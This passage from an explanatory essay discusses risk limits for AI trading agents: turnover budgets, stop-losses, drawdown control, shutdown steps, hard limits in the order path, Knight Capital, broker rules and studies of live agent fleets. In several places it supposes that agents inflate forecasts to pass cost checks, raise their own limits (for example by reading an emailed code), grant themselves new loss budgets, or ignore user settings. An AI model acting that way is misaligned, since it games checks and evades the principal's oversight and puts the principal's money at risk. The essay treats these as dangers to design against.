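A slower schedule is the easiest remedy. An agent that decides once a day makes 17 decisions in 17 days, compared with more than 11,000 at Claude's pace in the bitcoin trade. At one cent a call, the slower schedule also saves over 100 dollars, or 1% of a 10,000-dollar account. The agent may react late to real news, but the developer can partly address this by having software monitor the price and call the model only after a large move.

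An agent needs an explicit option to do nothing, but that isn't enough. Nof1's models could hold and still overtraded in the early runs. In a better design, the model outputs a target share of the account for each asset. Ordinary software then compares these targets with the current holdings and trades only when the difference falls outside the no-trade region. This makes doing nothing the default, so the model doesn't have to choose it at every call.

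The mandate can also include a *turnover budget*. If the principal will accept 1% a year in trading costs and each dollar traded costs 0.1%, the agent may trade ten times the account's value in a year, or about 400 dollars per trading day for a 10,000-dollar account. A system with FSReason's turnover would use up the year's budget in about 19 days. Trades that reduce the account's overall risk should not count against the budget, or an agent that has used it up could not get out of a dangerous position.

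Before each order, the agent can also write down the price gain it expects, while software estimates the fees, spread and slippage. The software blocks the order unless the expected gain is well above these costs, for example twice as high, in case the agent has overestimated the gain. Nof1's instructions already included the expected fees, so telling an agent about costs probably isn't enough to prevent excessive trading. A model could also learn to inflate its forecasts to get its orders through, so someone should regularly compare the forecasts with actual price changes.

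No published study appears to have tested these four remedies separately. The closest evidence comes from *EvolveTrade* (2026), which studied an agent that revises its trading policy from experience. The agent had lower turnover than a fixed-policy version in all six test periods. After trading costs of 0.1% per dollar traded, it had the highest return among the language-model methods in three of the six. An agent can therefore trade less without giving up returns, though the lower turnover may not explain this agent's returns.

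A principal can check his own agent for overtrading without an experiment. At the end of each month, he can compare the actual balance, after all fees and the cost of the model, with what the account would be worth if the agent had made no trades since the first day. One month's result is mostly luck, but if the no-trade value is higher after a year or two, the agent should probably trade much less.

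## When should the agent cut a loss or stop altogether?

An agent that trades rarely still has to decide what to do when a trade loses money. Suppose it bought 50 shares at $100 and they now trade at $90, so the account is down $500. The agent could sell the shares, reduce the risk of the whole account, or stop trading and leave the principal's money in cash.

Each of these decisions needs different evidence. Whether to sell the shares depends on where their price is likely to go. How much risk the account should carry depends on how much more the principal can afford to lose. Whether to keep trading depends on whether the agent still has an edge, and one bad trade is almost no evidence about that. An agent that quits after every loss will abandon good strategies, but if it only closes single positions, small losses can add up until the whole account is gone. Some professional investors therefore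 use several stops at once. Research Affiliates, the asset manager that published *Stop the Losses*, applies them to both individual positions and whole strategies.

### When a stop-loss rule helps

A *stop-loss rule* sells a position once it has lost a set amount. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, worked out when such a rule raises the expected return. Their rule moves all the money into cash when the return over a recent window falls below a threshold, and buys back after a period with a good enough return. It makes a difference only while the money is in cash, so its effect on the expected return is

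Δ = p × (return on cash − expected return of the position while the agent is out),

where *p* is the share of time spent in cash.

If prices follow a random walk, a past loss does not help predict the next return. The agent then gives up the position's usual return above cash, π, whenever it is out, so Δ = −pπ. For a share that should earn 5% a year more than cash, a rule that keeps the agent out a fifth of the time lowers its return by 1 percentage point a year and its volatility from 32% to about 29%. If the agent instead always held a fifth less of the share, it would give up the same return, but volatility would fall to about 26%.

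A stop can pay if losses tend to continue. Let ρ be the correlation between one period's return and the next, and σ the volatility per period. In Kaminski and Lo's model, a reasonable stop raises the expected return if

ρ ≥ π / σ.

For this share, π/σ is about 0.16 per year or 0.045 per month, so a monthly correlation of 0.045 would be enough before trading costs. But the agent would need more than 150 years of monthly returns to distinguish that from zero. If prices tend to revert, ρ is negative, and the rule costs more than under a random walk because the agent tends to sell just before a recovery.

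Kaminski and Lo also tested many versions of the rule on S&P 500 futures from 1993 to 2011, with Treasury futures in place of cash. Stops that reacted within days or weeks mostly lowered the return. Some that reacted over months raised it, in one case by 1.5%, and reduced volatility. They left out trading costs. Treasury prices tended to rise when shares fell, so part of the gain may have come from owning bonds at the right time.

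The analysis assumes that the position earns more than cash on average. Many agents don't meet this condition, including most of those that bet on football in KellyBench. A stop helps an agent without an edge by reducing its time in the market, but the agent would do better still by not starting.

The distance between the price and the stop matters too. *Stop loss and investment returns*, a paper on the website of the British actuarial profession, considers an asset with an expected return of 10% and a stop at −5%. The stop has a 1.7% chance of triggering if volatility is 5%, but a 69% chance if it is 20%. A stop that close to the price of a volatile share is triggered mostly by noise. CXO Advisory, a website that summarises investment research, describes a study in which tight stops lowered returns considerably, mainly through trading costs. Wide stops did better but still earned less than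 holding.

An agent therefore shouldn't expect a stop-loss to make money. It should sell mainly when it would no longer buy the position at today's price. The stop-loss is there in case the agent's estimate is wrong, and should be set far enough away that ordinary price movements rarely trigger it.

### Price gaps

A *stop order* tells the broker to sell once the market price falls to a set level. The order fills at the best available price, which may be well below that level. Suppose the agent buys 50 shares at $100 and places a stop at $95, and the company announces bad results after the market closes. The first trade the next morning is at $88, and the order fills there. The principal loses $600, or 12%, instead of the planned $250.

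A *stop-limit order* also sets a lowest acceptable price, such as $94. In this example the order wouldn't fill, and the principal would still own shares worth $88. If the agent has no order with the broker and checks the price itself once a day, it will usually sell below the stop price even without bad news. With a daily volatility of 2%, the average loss at a 5% stop would be around 6%.

The agent should therefore size the position to allow for a gap. If the principal can lose at most $250 on the trade and a 12% overnight fall is plausible, the position should be no larger than about $2,080, even with a stop at 5%.

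Simulated results can hide this problem, because a simulation that fills every stop exactly at its level makes the agent's losses look smaller than they would be in live trading. Xia and colleagues reviewed 80 complete trading agents and found descriptions of how the test executed orders for only 47.

### Automatic selling orders

A stop order can also help investors who know they should sell a losing position but keep putting it off. This reluctance is still common. Chen and Ren (2026) studied 11,323 real portfolios on the Chinese platform Xueqiu in *Corporate Transparency and the Disposition Effect*. Investors were about 2.3 percentage points more likely to sell a share when it showed a gain, a large difference given that they sold in only 3.4% of all observations.

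In *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect* (2016), Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy had 72 people trade six assets in a laboratory to test whether automatic orders reduce this effect. In each round, an asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each asset had a fixed chance of rising, between 40% and 60%, which the participants didn't know. A falling price therefore suggested a bad asset, and keeping that asset was usually a mistake.

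One group sold only by hand. Another could set price limits at which the computer would sell for them. A third could also set limits, but the computer only sent them a message when the price reached one. The table gives sales as a share of the opportunities to sell.

| Group | Losing assets sold | Winning assets sold |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5.9% | 14.1% |
| Automatic sale | 25.2% | 14.6% |
| Reminder only | 5.0% | 13.8% |

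In one experiment, automatic orders made people sell far more of their losing assets, while reminders made no difference. Participants could buy an asset back at the same price after an automatic sale, but they generally didn't. They seem to have been willing to be out of the position but unwilling to order the sale themselves once they had a loss. The samples were small, and 7 of the 22 people analysed in the automatic group set no limits. Selling losers was also the right choice by design, so the experiment doesn't show whether stops are profitable in a real market.

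An instruction in the mandate to sell after a 10% loss is like the reminder, because the model reads it and then still decides whether to sell. An order already placed with the broker is like the automatic sale. It is uncertain whether models need this kind of commitment, because the evidence that they hold on to losing positions is weak. Still, one fleet of agents in production has tested *bracket orders*, which combine a stop with a profit target. The broker's order also has the advantage of working while the model isn't running.

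But an automatic order can reflect the same bias. De Winne, Palan and Luong (2026), in *Retail Investors’ Disposition Effect and Order Choices*, found that investors with a losing position were more likely to set their selling price at or above what they had paid, so the order would execute only if the loss disappeared first.

### Reducing risk as the account falls

An agent can respect every stop and still lose 5% on one share after another. Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, studied an investor who wants to limit the loss of the whole account. The account must never fall below a fixed share α of its highest value so far. For a common family of utility functions, which includes the logarithm behind the Kelly fraction, the best risky exposure is proportional to the distance from this floor:

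exposure = k × (V − αM),

where V is the account's current value, M is its peak and *k* is a multiplier. With a floor at 80% of the peak and a multiplier of 2, an account that peaked at 100 would hold the following.

| Account value | Distance to the floor | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 95 | 15 | 30 |
| 90 | 10 | 20 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |

If the account reaches a new peak of 110, the floor rises to 88 and stays there when the value falls again.

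Drawdown control is the opposite of doubling, which raises the stake after every loss. The account often recovers more slowly, but a losing streak can't ruin it unless the price jumps past the floor.

A drawdown limit is also easier for a principal to choose than a utility function, and *The Numéraire Property and Long-Term Growth Optimality for Drawdown-Constrained Investments* proposes stating risk attitudes this way. The limit doesn't determine the multiplier *k*, though. According to *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013), *k* is the ordinary Kelly fraction for an investor who wants the fastest growth under the limit. A multiplier of 2 suits a fund with 16% volatility that should earn 5% more than cash. The more volatile share from earlier has a Kelly fraction of 50%, so its exposure at the peak should be 10 instead of 40.

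These results assume that the agent can adjust its position continuously. *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (2005) proves that the strategy can lose its growth advantage when trades happen at intervals. The portfolio can also fall below its floor if the price drops by more than 1/*k* between two adjustments, where *k* is the multiplier. That is a drop of more than 50% for a multiplier of 2 and 25% for a multiplier of 4. *Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators* (2009) modelled a similar strategy with a fixed floor and sudden price jumps. The portfolio fell below the floor in 0.1% of cases with a multiplier of 2, 5.7% with 4 and 15.5% with 6.

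*On Control of Drawdown* (Hsieh, 2026) gives the exact condition for guaranteeing a loss limit. At every step, the largest possible loss on the positions, including trading costs, must not exceed the distance to the floor. If the agent were certain that a fund never falls more than 10% in a day, it could use a multiplier of up to 10, which means holding up to 10 times that distance in the fund. An agent that always holds the same share of its capital in the fund would have to keep that share below 0.9% to guarantee the 20% limit over a year, because it would have to survive 252 such days in a row. Adjusting the exposure therefore allows much larger positions under the same limit. However, the guarantee holds only if no day is worse than the agent assumed. Hsieh's simulations draw their returns from 2,910 past trading days, so they can't include a day worse than any of those.

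### Missing the recovery

Drawdown control gives up part of the gain when prices recover. Suppose the price falls 25% before the agent adjusts. The account drops from 100 to 90, and the agent cuts its exposure to 20. If the price then returns to its old level, the account gains 6.67 and ends at 96.67. An agent that had left its position alone would be back at 100. If the price halves before the agent adjusts, the account falls to its floor of 80 with no exposure, and it stays there however far the price recovers. *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance* (2024) describes this lockout as a drawback of strategies with a floor.

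Hsieh (2023), in *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading*, studied the problem using a global stock fund from January 2020 to September 2022. The strategy had a 10% drawdown limit and a multiplier of 8.5, and it couldn't borrow.

| Strategy | Return | Reported maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | +10.6% | 34.2% |
| Drawdown control | −8.4% | 10.0% |
| Drawdown control with restarts | +21.0% | 10.0% |

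Drawdown control without restarts stayed within its limit during the pandemic crash but then had too little exposure to benefit from the recovery. The version with restarts reset the measured drawdown to zero whenever it came within one percentage point of the limit, then continued with a smaller multiplier.

The restarts weaken the protection. If an account loses 9%, restarts and loses another 9%, it is 17% below its peak, even though neither loss reached 10%. Restarting also works better when a crash is followed by a quick recovery. In a long decline, every restart would have put more of the principal's money at risk.

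### How long a lost edge stays hidden

An edge can disappear because other traders copy the strategy, costs rise or the market changes. Suppose an agent's trades earn 0.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 2%. After *n* trades, the standard error of the average is 2%/√n. For the average to be two standard errors above zero, the agent needs

n = (2 × 2 / 0.1)² = 1,600 trades.

At one trade a day, that takes more than six years. If the edge then disappears, the agent needs about as many new trades to notice, and more if it keeps averaging in the earlier good results.

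An agent that waits for statistical proof that its edge has gone may lose more than the principal allows. With positions of $5,000, an edge of 0.1% is worth $5 a trade. If higher costs turn this into an average loss of $5, the agent needs about 400 trades to tell the difference, and by then it will have lost $2,000 on average. The example mandate allowed a total loss of $1,500, which the agent would probably exceed before it had an answer. The mandate therefore needs a *loss budget*, an amount at which trading ends whether or not anyone can explain the loss.

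Reaching the $1,500 loss limit doesn't prove that the edge is gone. An agent that still earns an average of $5 a trade has about a 17% chance of losing $1,500 at some point within 400 trades, compared with 78% for an agent that loses an average of $5 a trade. If the principal initially put the chance that the edge had turned into a loss at 10%, reaching the limit should raise it to about a third, and the next trade would still earn almost $2 on average.

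The agent should stop here because it has lost the $1,500 the principal agreed to risk, even though statistics alone would favour continuing. Kaminski and Lo's analysis of markets that switch between good and bad periods also favours continuing. With these numbers, a stop raises the expected profit only if at least half the time it keeps the agent out of the market falls in a bad period.

The agent may also have reason to stop long before it has spent the budget. It can often detect a failing strategy sooner by checking whether the reason for its edge holds than by measuring profit. If the strategy depends on low fees and the exchange doubles them, the agent doesn't need results from 400 trades to see the problem. It can also score its forecasts for trades it didn't make, which gives it much more data. In one KellyBench run, the agent did this with past matches and found before its first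 bet that its probabilities were no better than the market's.

The mandate should fix the dates of these tests in advance. An agent that checks after every trade will eventually see a result two standard errors below its expected profit by chance, even if its edge hasn't changed.

### Shutting down safely

Switching the agent off doesn't remove the risk, because its open positions can still lose money. In the earlier example, a 10% price fall raised the account's leverage from 5 to 9. If the agent stops then with the position still open, a further fall of about 6.4% triggers a forced sale by the lender. Cancelling every open order also removes the stop orders that protect existing positions. An advertising campaign keeps spending $500 a day after the agent stops, until someone pauses it.

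Selling everything immediately can also be a mistake. According to CXO Advisory's summary, the gap between buying and selling prices often becomes very wide in a crash, so a forced sale may be the most expensive trade the agent ever makes. Barings' loss grew by another £100 million while others closed Leeson's positions. Selling $5,000 of a heavily traded share usually costs only a few dollars, so the agent should sell. For an option that few people trade, it should compare the cost of selling with the risk of waiting. Suppose a sale costs $100 today and would probably cost $20 tomorrow. Waiting would probably save $80, but if the position's daily volatility is $300 and the principal can lose only another $200, the agent should sell today.

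A shutdown could follow this order:

1. Refuse every order that would increase the account's overall exposure.
2. Cancel open orders that would add exposure, but keep each protective stop until its position is closed.
3. Ask the broker for the actual positions, since an order may have filled in the meantime.
4. Close positions with borrowed money first, then those that remove the most risk for each dollar of trading cost. Close a hedge together with the position it protects.
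5. Check that every order has filled, and tell the principal what remains, what the account has lost and why trading ended.

The mandate should also set a deadline for selling positions that are expensive to close, so that the agent doesn't hold a losing trade indefinitely while waiting for a better price.

The agent can decide to buy back a single share if it would open the position now holding only cash. Drawdown control also raises exposure again without anyone's permission as the account recovers. But only the principal should be able to restart trading after the loss budget is used up, because a restart puts new money at risk. An agent that granted itself a new 15% budget after each stop would have lost 39% of the account by the third stop. The principal can take time to decide, since a week's delay costs only about $25 at one trade a day and an edge of $5 a trade.

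The principal and the agent should agree on these rules before the first trade, because after a loss it is easy to find a reason to give the position more time, and a language model can write a convincing one in seconds. The agent should be free to reduce risk earlier than the rules require, but it shouldn't be able to move a stop further away or increase the budget. The principal should loosen a rule only while the account holds no positions.

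## Which limits should the agent be unable to change?

The agent should be unable to loosen any limit whose breach could cost the principal more than he has agreed to lose. For the $10,000 account, these limits include the $1,500 loss budget, the ban on borrowing and the maximum position. The agent can decide freely within them.

A principal can write a limit into the prompt or have software enforce it. If a limit such as "never hold more than $4,800 of shares" is only in the prompt, the model may still write an order that breaks it. Software can enforce the limit in the *order path*, which lies between the agent's decision and its execution. When the model's reply contains an order, the software calculates what the account would hold if the order filled, and refuses the order if those holdings would break a limit. A limit enforced this way is a *hard limit* if the model can't change it.

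A model that obeys its prompt on 99.9% of orders still has a 63% chance of at least one breach over 1,000 orders, and nothing limits the size of that breach. In KellyBench, one garbled command staked 98% of the agent's money. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns in *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* that a model may also misread a reply as permission to spend, or pay twice after an unexpected retry. AWS therefore wants spending limits enforced outside the model.

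An agent may still be able to change a limit that is stored outside the model. If it can run commands on the computer where the limits are stored, it can edit them, and if it has the password to the broker's settings page, it can raise them there. The safest place for a limit is with the broker, behind a login that the agent doesn't have. Conditions that software can't measure, such as whether a trade fits the principal's purpose, still belong in the prompt.

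### Nine limits for a 10,000-dollar account

| Limit | Example | Failure it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | 1,000 dollars | A wrong quantity, such as 500 shares instead of 50 |
| Total exposure | 4,800 dollars of shares at a daily volatility of 2%, less if volatility rises | Many acceptable orders that add up to too much |
| Leverage | No borrowing | A forced sale by the lender, or a loss larger than the capital |
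| Concentration | 2,000 dollars in one company | Bad news about a single company |
| Daily loss | 300 dollars | A strategy or program that has suddenly stopped working |
| Turnover | 8,000 dollars a month | Overtrading |
| Permitted instruments | US shares and funds | A product that can lose money in ways the principal didn't expect |
| Price bounds | Within 2% of the current market price | A misplaced decimal point, or an order when hardly anyone is trading |
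| Kill switch | One button for the principal | Anything the other limits missed |

The opening purchase of 50 shares at $100 would have broken three of these limits. The limits' values are only a starting point, but they should follow from the mandate. For example, the exposure limit comes from the mandate's maximum one-day expected shortfall of $200.

The daily loss has to include open positions at current prices. Otherwise an agent that closes its winners and keeps its losers will never reach the limit.

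### Why a cap on each order isn't enough

Suppose the only limit is 1,000 dollars per order, and the account has 10,000 dollars of capital and allows leverage of 5. The software prompts the agent every three minutes, and the agent buys 1,000 dollars of shares each time. After two and a half hours it has placed 50 orders and holds 50,000 dollars of shares. Every order complied with the limit, but a 2% fall would now cost 1,000 dollars, or 10% of the capital. With a total limit of 4,800 dollars, the software would have refused the fifth order, and the same fall would have cost 80 dollars.

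The total also has to include orders that haven't filled yet. Suppose the agent holds 3,800 dollars of a fund and sends three orders for another 1,000 dollars each before any of them fills. If the software compares each order only with the current holding, all three pass, and the agent ends up with 6,800 dollars. The software should check the worst case instead. If *P* is the position, *B* the value of all unfilled buy orders and *S* the value of all unfilled sell orders, including the new one, it should accept the order only if

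max(|P + B|, |P − S|) ≤ limit.

Unfilled buy and sell orders can't offset each other here, because one may fill without the other.

All copies of the agent need to share one running total. If two copies each read that $1,000 of the limit is left and both use it, the account exceeds the limit by $1,000. The software should reserve the amount in the same step that approves the order. It should also give every intended trade its own number and refuse a second order with the same number, so that a retry can't buy twice.

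### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital built up unwanted positions in 45 minutes that cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how this happened.

Knight used a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function was supposed to stop when a customer's order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted filled shares and never retested the function, so it no longer stopped when an order was filled.

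The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while filling 212 small customer orders. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would have done little. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold short. Its *net* exposure, the difference between the two, was only $350 million, while its *gross* exposure, their sum, was $6.65 billion. An agent needs a limit on both, since a limit on net exposure alone would have missed most of Knight's position.

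Knight had set a maximum gross position of 2 million dollars for the account that collected these trades, but no software enforced it. The positions grew by an average of about 2.5 million dollars per second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the trading almost immediately.

Knight relied on people to watch a monitoring screen instead. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the screen didn't display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent 97 emails that named the error, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the fault while the router was still trading by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old function too. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system.

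Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first enforcement action under the American market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). No AI was involved, but the software around an AI agent can fail in the same way if it never records that an order has filled.

### Rules for brokers and trading firms

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010 and applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). A broker's controls must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. They must also block apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. The broker has to review the controls every year,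 and its chief executive must certify them.

The rule is still in force, and brokers still break it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, the regulator's guidance on common violations, lists limits set at unreasonable levels, separate controls that nobody considers together, and temporary increases that are never reversed. It also criticises brokers that let an exchange set their limits for them. If an agent's principal raises a limit for one trade, the software should restore the old value automatically so that the increase doesn't become permanent.

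In the European Union, trading firms that use algorithms must follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. The firm must check each order's price, value and volume before sending it, and must limit how many messages it sends to the exchange. Every order counts towards these limits as soon as the firm sends it. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch the strategy off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm also needs a kill function that can cancel all its unfilled orders immediately. All of these requirements except the kill function are in Article 15, *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, whose current version has applied since January 3, 2018.

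RTS 6 also requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds. At Knight's average pace, the router would have added about $12 million in positions in that time, so an alert can't replace an automatic block.

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains how it reads these rules in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It distinguishes *hard blocks* from *soft blocks*, which warn traders but let them continue. A trader shouldn't be able to get past a hard block by changing its settings or splitting the order. When software splits a large order, ESMA expects the firm to cap the original order as well as the parts. It also expects the firm to compare the running total with the original order in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop, a check that would have caught Knight's error.

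The briefing also covers AI, which RTS 6 doesn't mention. Firms should take into account the risks of trading signals from generative AI when they design their controls. If software chooses an order's price, quantity or timing, the rules for algorithmic trading apply even if a human confirms the order.

Both sets of rules are good models for an agent's limits, but they don't replace those limits, because they protect the broker and the market more than the customer's savings. A customer who pays in cash poses little credit risk to the broker, so an agent could lose most of the 10,000 dollars without reaching the broker's limit. It is also unclear who is responsible in Europe when a private customer's agent sends the orders. If one party's algorithm generates an order, another party executes it and only one of the two is an investment firm, ESMA holds that firm responsible. This might cover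 a broker whose customers connect their own agents, but the ESMA briefing mainly concerns professional traders.

### Two fleets of trading agents

The most detailed evidence on how such controls work with AI agents comes from the DX Research Group, which ran two trading platforms in 2026 and published the results that September in a preprint, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. The group studied its own product, and outsiders can see only summary data from the second platform. But it reports that its agents lost money and that it retracted three earlier findings, which is a reason to take the rest seriously.

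| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February 26 to March 18 | June 8 to August 15 |
| Agents | 3,505 vaults (accounts on a blockchain) | 500 to 599 in total, 91 to 117 active at a time |
| Money | Real | Mostly paper accounts of 10,000 dollars |
| Market | 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies with no business behind them | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Main model | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.7-plus |
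| Activity | 7.5 million model calls, about 300,000 blockchain actions | 231,638 turns, 14,596 executed orders |
| Share in profit | 16.2% of vaults | 15% of active agents in the last week |

The first fleet paid a 2.3% fee on every trade, and its median vault returned 0.492 times the money put in. The second fleet lost $217,000 by late July at a uniform fee and would have lost $148,000 without fees, so fees account for only about a third of the loss.

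Users of both platforms set five sliders from 1 to 5, including one for risk tolerance and one for trading frequency, and could also write instructions in their own words. In the second fleet, each step on the risk slider raised leverage by about 0.43, so moving it from 1 to 5 added about 1.7. If users named a leverage in their instructions, the agent usually followed it closely. The group's figures suggest that users set the leverage, by slider or in words, and the models hardly adjusted it to the market. For leverage, the figures support this simpler conclusion better than the group's own, which is that the controls around a model matter more than the strategy text.

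The group divided 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how volatile the asset had been over the previous 24 hours.

| Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Positions liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
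| 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

The median leverage was the same in every group, although the most volatile assets moved 5.7 times as much as the least volatile. Positions even tended to be larger in volatile assets. At a leverage of 5, the platform's rules trigger liquidation after a price fall of about 19.7%. That fall is about 13 times the daily volatility of the least volatile assets, but only 2.3 times that of the most volatile.

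The software should limit leverage multiplied by volatility, because an ordinary leverage cap would treat a leverage of 5 the same way for all of these assets. If the limit allowed a leverage of 5 in the least volatile group, it would allow about 0.9 in the most volatile.

Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing positions. Of the 205, 128 (62%) had the same settings: the agent followed price trends and the frequency slider was at 5. About 18% of positions with these settings ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4% of the others. Users chose the settings themselves, so part of the difference may come from bolder users writing riskier instructions. A platform could still cap the leverage for this combination before anyone uses it, without having to predict which trades will fail.

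The display also influenced which assets the agents chose. The software showed each agent nine assets: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. These made up 46.5% of purchases and short sales, compared with the 8.9% expected from random picks. Big price moves might attract a trader anyway, so the group compared the third-biggest gainer, which the agents saw, with the fourth, which they didn't. Market conditions for the two were very similar, but agents chose the third about 1.75 times as often. A developer who decides what to display is therefore setting a kind of limit, perhaps without realising it. If the principal doesn't want an asset in his account, the agent's screen shouldn't show it, and the order path should reject orders for it.

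### Instructions and stops in the two fleets

The group also tried to make agents more careful by having them calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. Doing so didn't change the size of their positions, so it was no substitute for a limit. Of the positions where they stated it, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the rest. The statement probably didn't cause the liquidations. Agents may have mentioned the distance more often when they planned a risky trade.

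Sliders can also give a false impression of control. In the first fleet, some users set trading activity to the lowest level but urged trading in their written instructions. Their agents traded on 3.95% of calls instead of 1.51%. In the second fleet, written instructions often led agents to trade far more than the frequency slider allowed. A principal could easily mistake such a slider for a hard limit, so the platform should state which controls can block an order and which only influence the model.

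Deleting an instruction doesn't always stop an agent from following it, either. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it still cited that strategy three weeks later. The text was still in the agent's memory. A limit in the order path doesn't depend on what that memory contains.

A fixed stop and profit target worked better than instructions. The group compared the agents' actual exits with an order that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The order improved the result by an average of 0.39% per position (confidence interval 0.21% to 0.57%). About 60% of the improvement came from positions that would otherwise have ended in liquidation.

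The result needs some caution because the platform's paper accounts fill orders at the current price, while real stops would sometimes fill at worse prices. But the platform also liquidated positions later than the real exchange would, so the stops might have prevented more liquidations in practice. The group tested 16 ways of closing positions, and even the best lost about 0.1% per position. Stops limited the losses of agents without an edge, as expected from the theory of stop-loss rules.

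Some stops were also never placed. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions had no protection because the software hit a quota when it tried to place the stop and couldn't try again. An agent that believed its stop was in place might have taken more risk than it would have without one. The group recommends placing the position and its stop as a single order, so that the exchange accepts both or neither. If an exchange doesn't offer this, the software should check that the stop exists and close the position if it doesn't.

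A test of three frontier models gives no reason to relax these limits for a stronger model. The group replayed 416 situations from its platform with the three models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. The test used frozen situations over a short period, so it doesn't rule out that a stronger model would do better in live trading.

Limits on a single account cannot prevent some kinds of harm. In the first fleet, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same memecoin within an hour on March 1. Each purchase may have been small for its owner, but together they were enough to move the price. Only the platform can see the combined exposure, so it needs its own limit across all customers.

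### Spending limits

Payment services for agents now offer similar limits. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, provides wallets that an agent can spend from. Circle's *Custom policies* explains that anyone who sets a limit must choose four caps, for a single payment, a day, a week and a month. If the principal chooses 50, 200, 500 and 1,000 dollars, the daily cap alone would allow 6,000 dollars in a 30-day month, but the monthly cap stops the agent at 1,000.

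The caps cover only USDC and its euro equivalent, and they don't restrict which blockchain programs the agent can pay. A principal who wants that restriction has to add a list of permitted recipients. Circle notes that the policies also don't work on test networks, so the principal has to test them with small amounts of real money.

Changing a cap requires a code that Circle sends by email. Many people would like an agent to handle their email, but an agent that can read that inbox could use the code to raise its own limit. The principal should have the codes sent to an inbox the agent can't read.

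PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that Coinbase's wallets for agents let users cap individual payments and the total for a session. A session cap has the same weakness as a cap on each order. If the agent can start new sessions, it can spend the maximum in each one, so the principal also needs a cap over a fixed period. PaymentsJournal's *Coinbase Unveils Agentic Wallets to Power Autonomous AI Spending and Investing* quotes a warning that losses can add up quickly if someone takes control of an agent.

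These caps ensure that if the principal finds a mistake on the bill after a month, it is one he can afford. They don't ensure that each purchase is worthwhile, since the agent could still buy twenty useless data sets for 50 dollars each in a month.

### What limits cost

A limit sometimes stops a good trade, but the cost is usually smaller than it looks because growth is fairly flat near the Kelly fraction. An account limited to 80% of that fraction loses only about 4% of its growth.

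Forced sales can be more expensive. Suppose the agent holds 1,900 dollars of one share and the price rises by 10%. The position is now worth 2,090 dollars and exceeds the concentration limit, although the agent made no trade. If the software sells immediately, the principal pays trading costs and perhaps tax to correct a small excess. The software should instead refuse further purchases and give the agent a few days to reduce the position. Waiting is riskier with borrowed money, because leverage can keep rising in the meantime.

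The daily loss limit should be set with similar care. With 5,000 dollars in the example share, the account has a volatility of 100 dollars a day. If returns follow a bell curve and the software checks continuously, the account would hit a 100-dollar loss limit on about one day in three and a 300-dollar limit about once in 370 trading days. In real markets, it will hit even the wider limit more often. When the account hits its limit, the software could block trades that add risk for the rest of the day without selling everything.

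Limits can also prevent the agent from closing a position. Suppose a share falls from $100 to $88 overnight and the price bound still uses yesterday's close. The software will reject every realistic sell order as priced too low. Price bounds should therefore follow the current market price. With a cap of $1,000 per order, the agent needs five orders to sell $4,800 of shares. A turnover limit could stop it halfway unless the limit exempts orders that reduce the account's overall risk.

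The kill switch has a similar gap. Under RTS 6, it cancels unfilled orders but doesn't close positions, so a principal who presses it still needs the shutdown procedure from the previous section.

Perhaps the greatest drawback of fixed limits is false security. A principal who sees a list of limits may trust the agent with more money, even though a limit may be too high to matter, apply to only one of two accounts, or fail without anyone noticing. The best remedy is to test each limit before the agent starts and after every software update. For example, if the cap is $1,000, the principal can submit a buy order for $1,001, priced too low to fill, and check that the software refuses it because of its size. He should also test whether a sell order still goes through after the account has reached its daily loss limit.

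## When should a human approve the agent's decisions?

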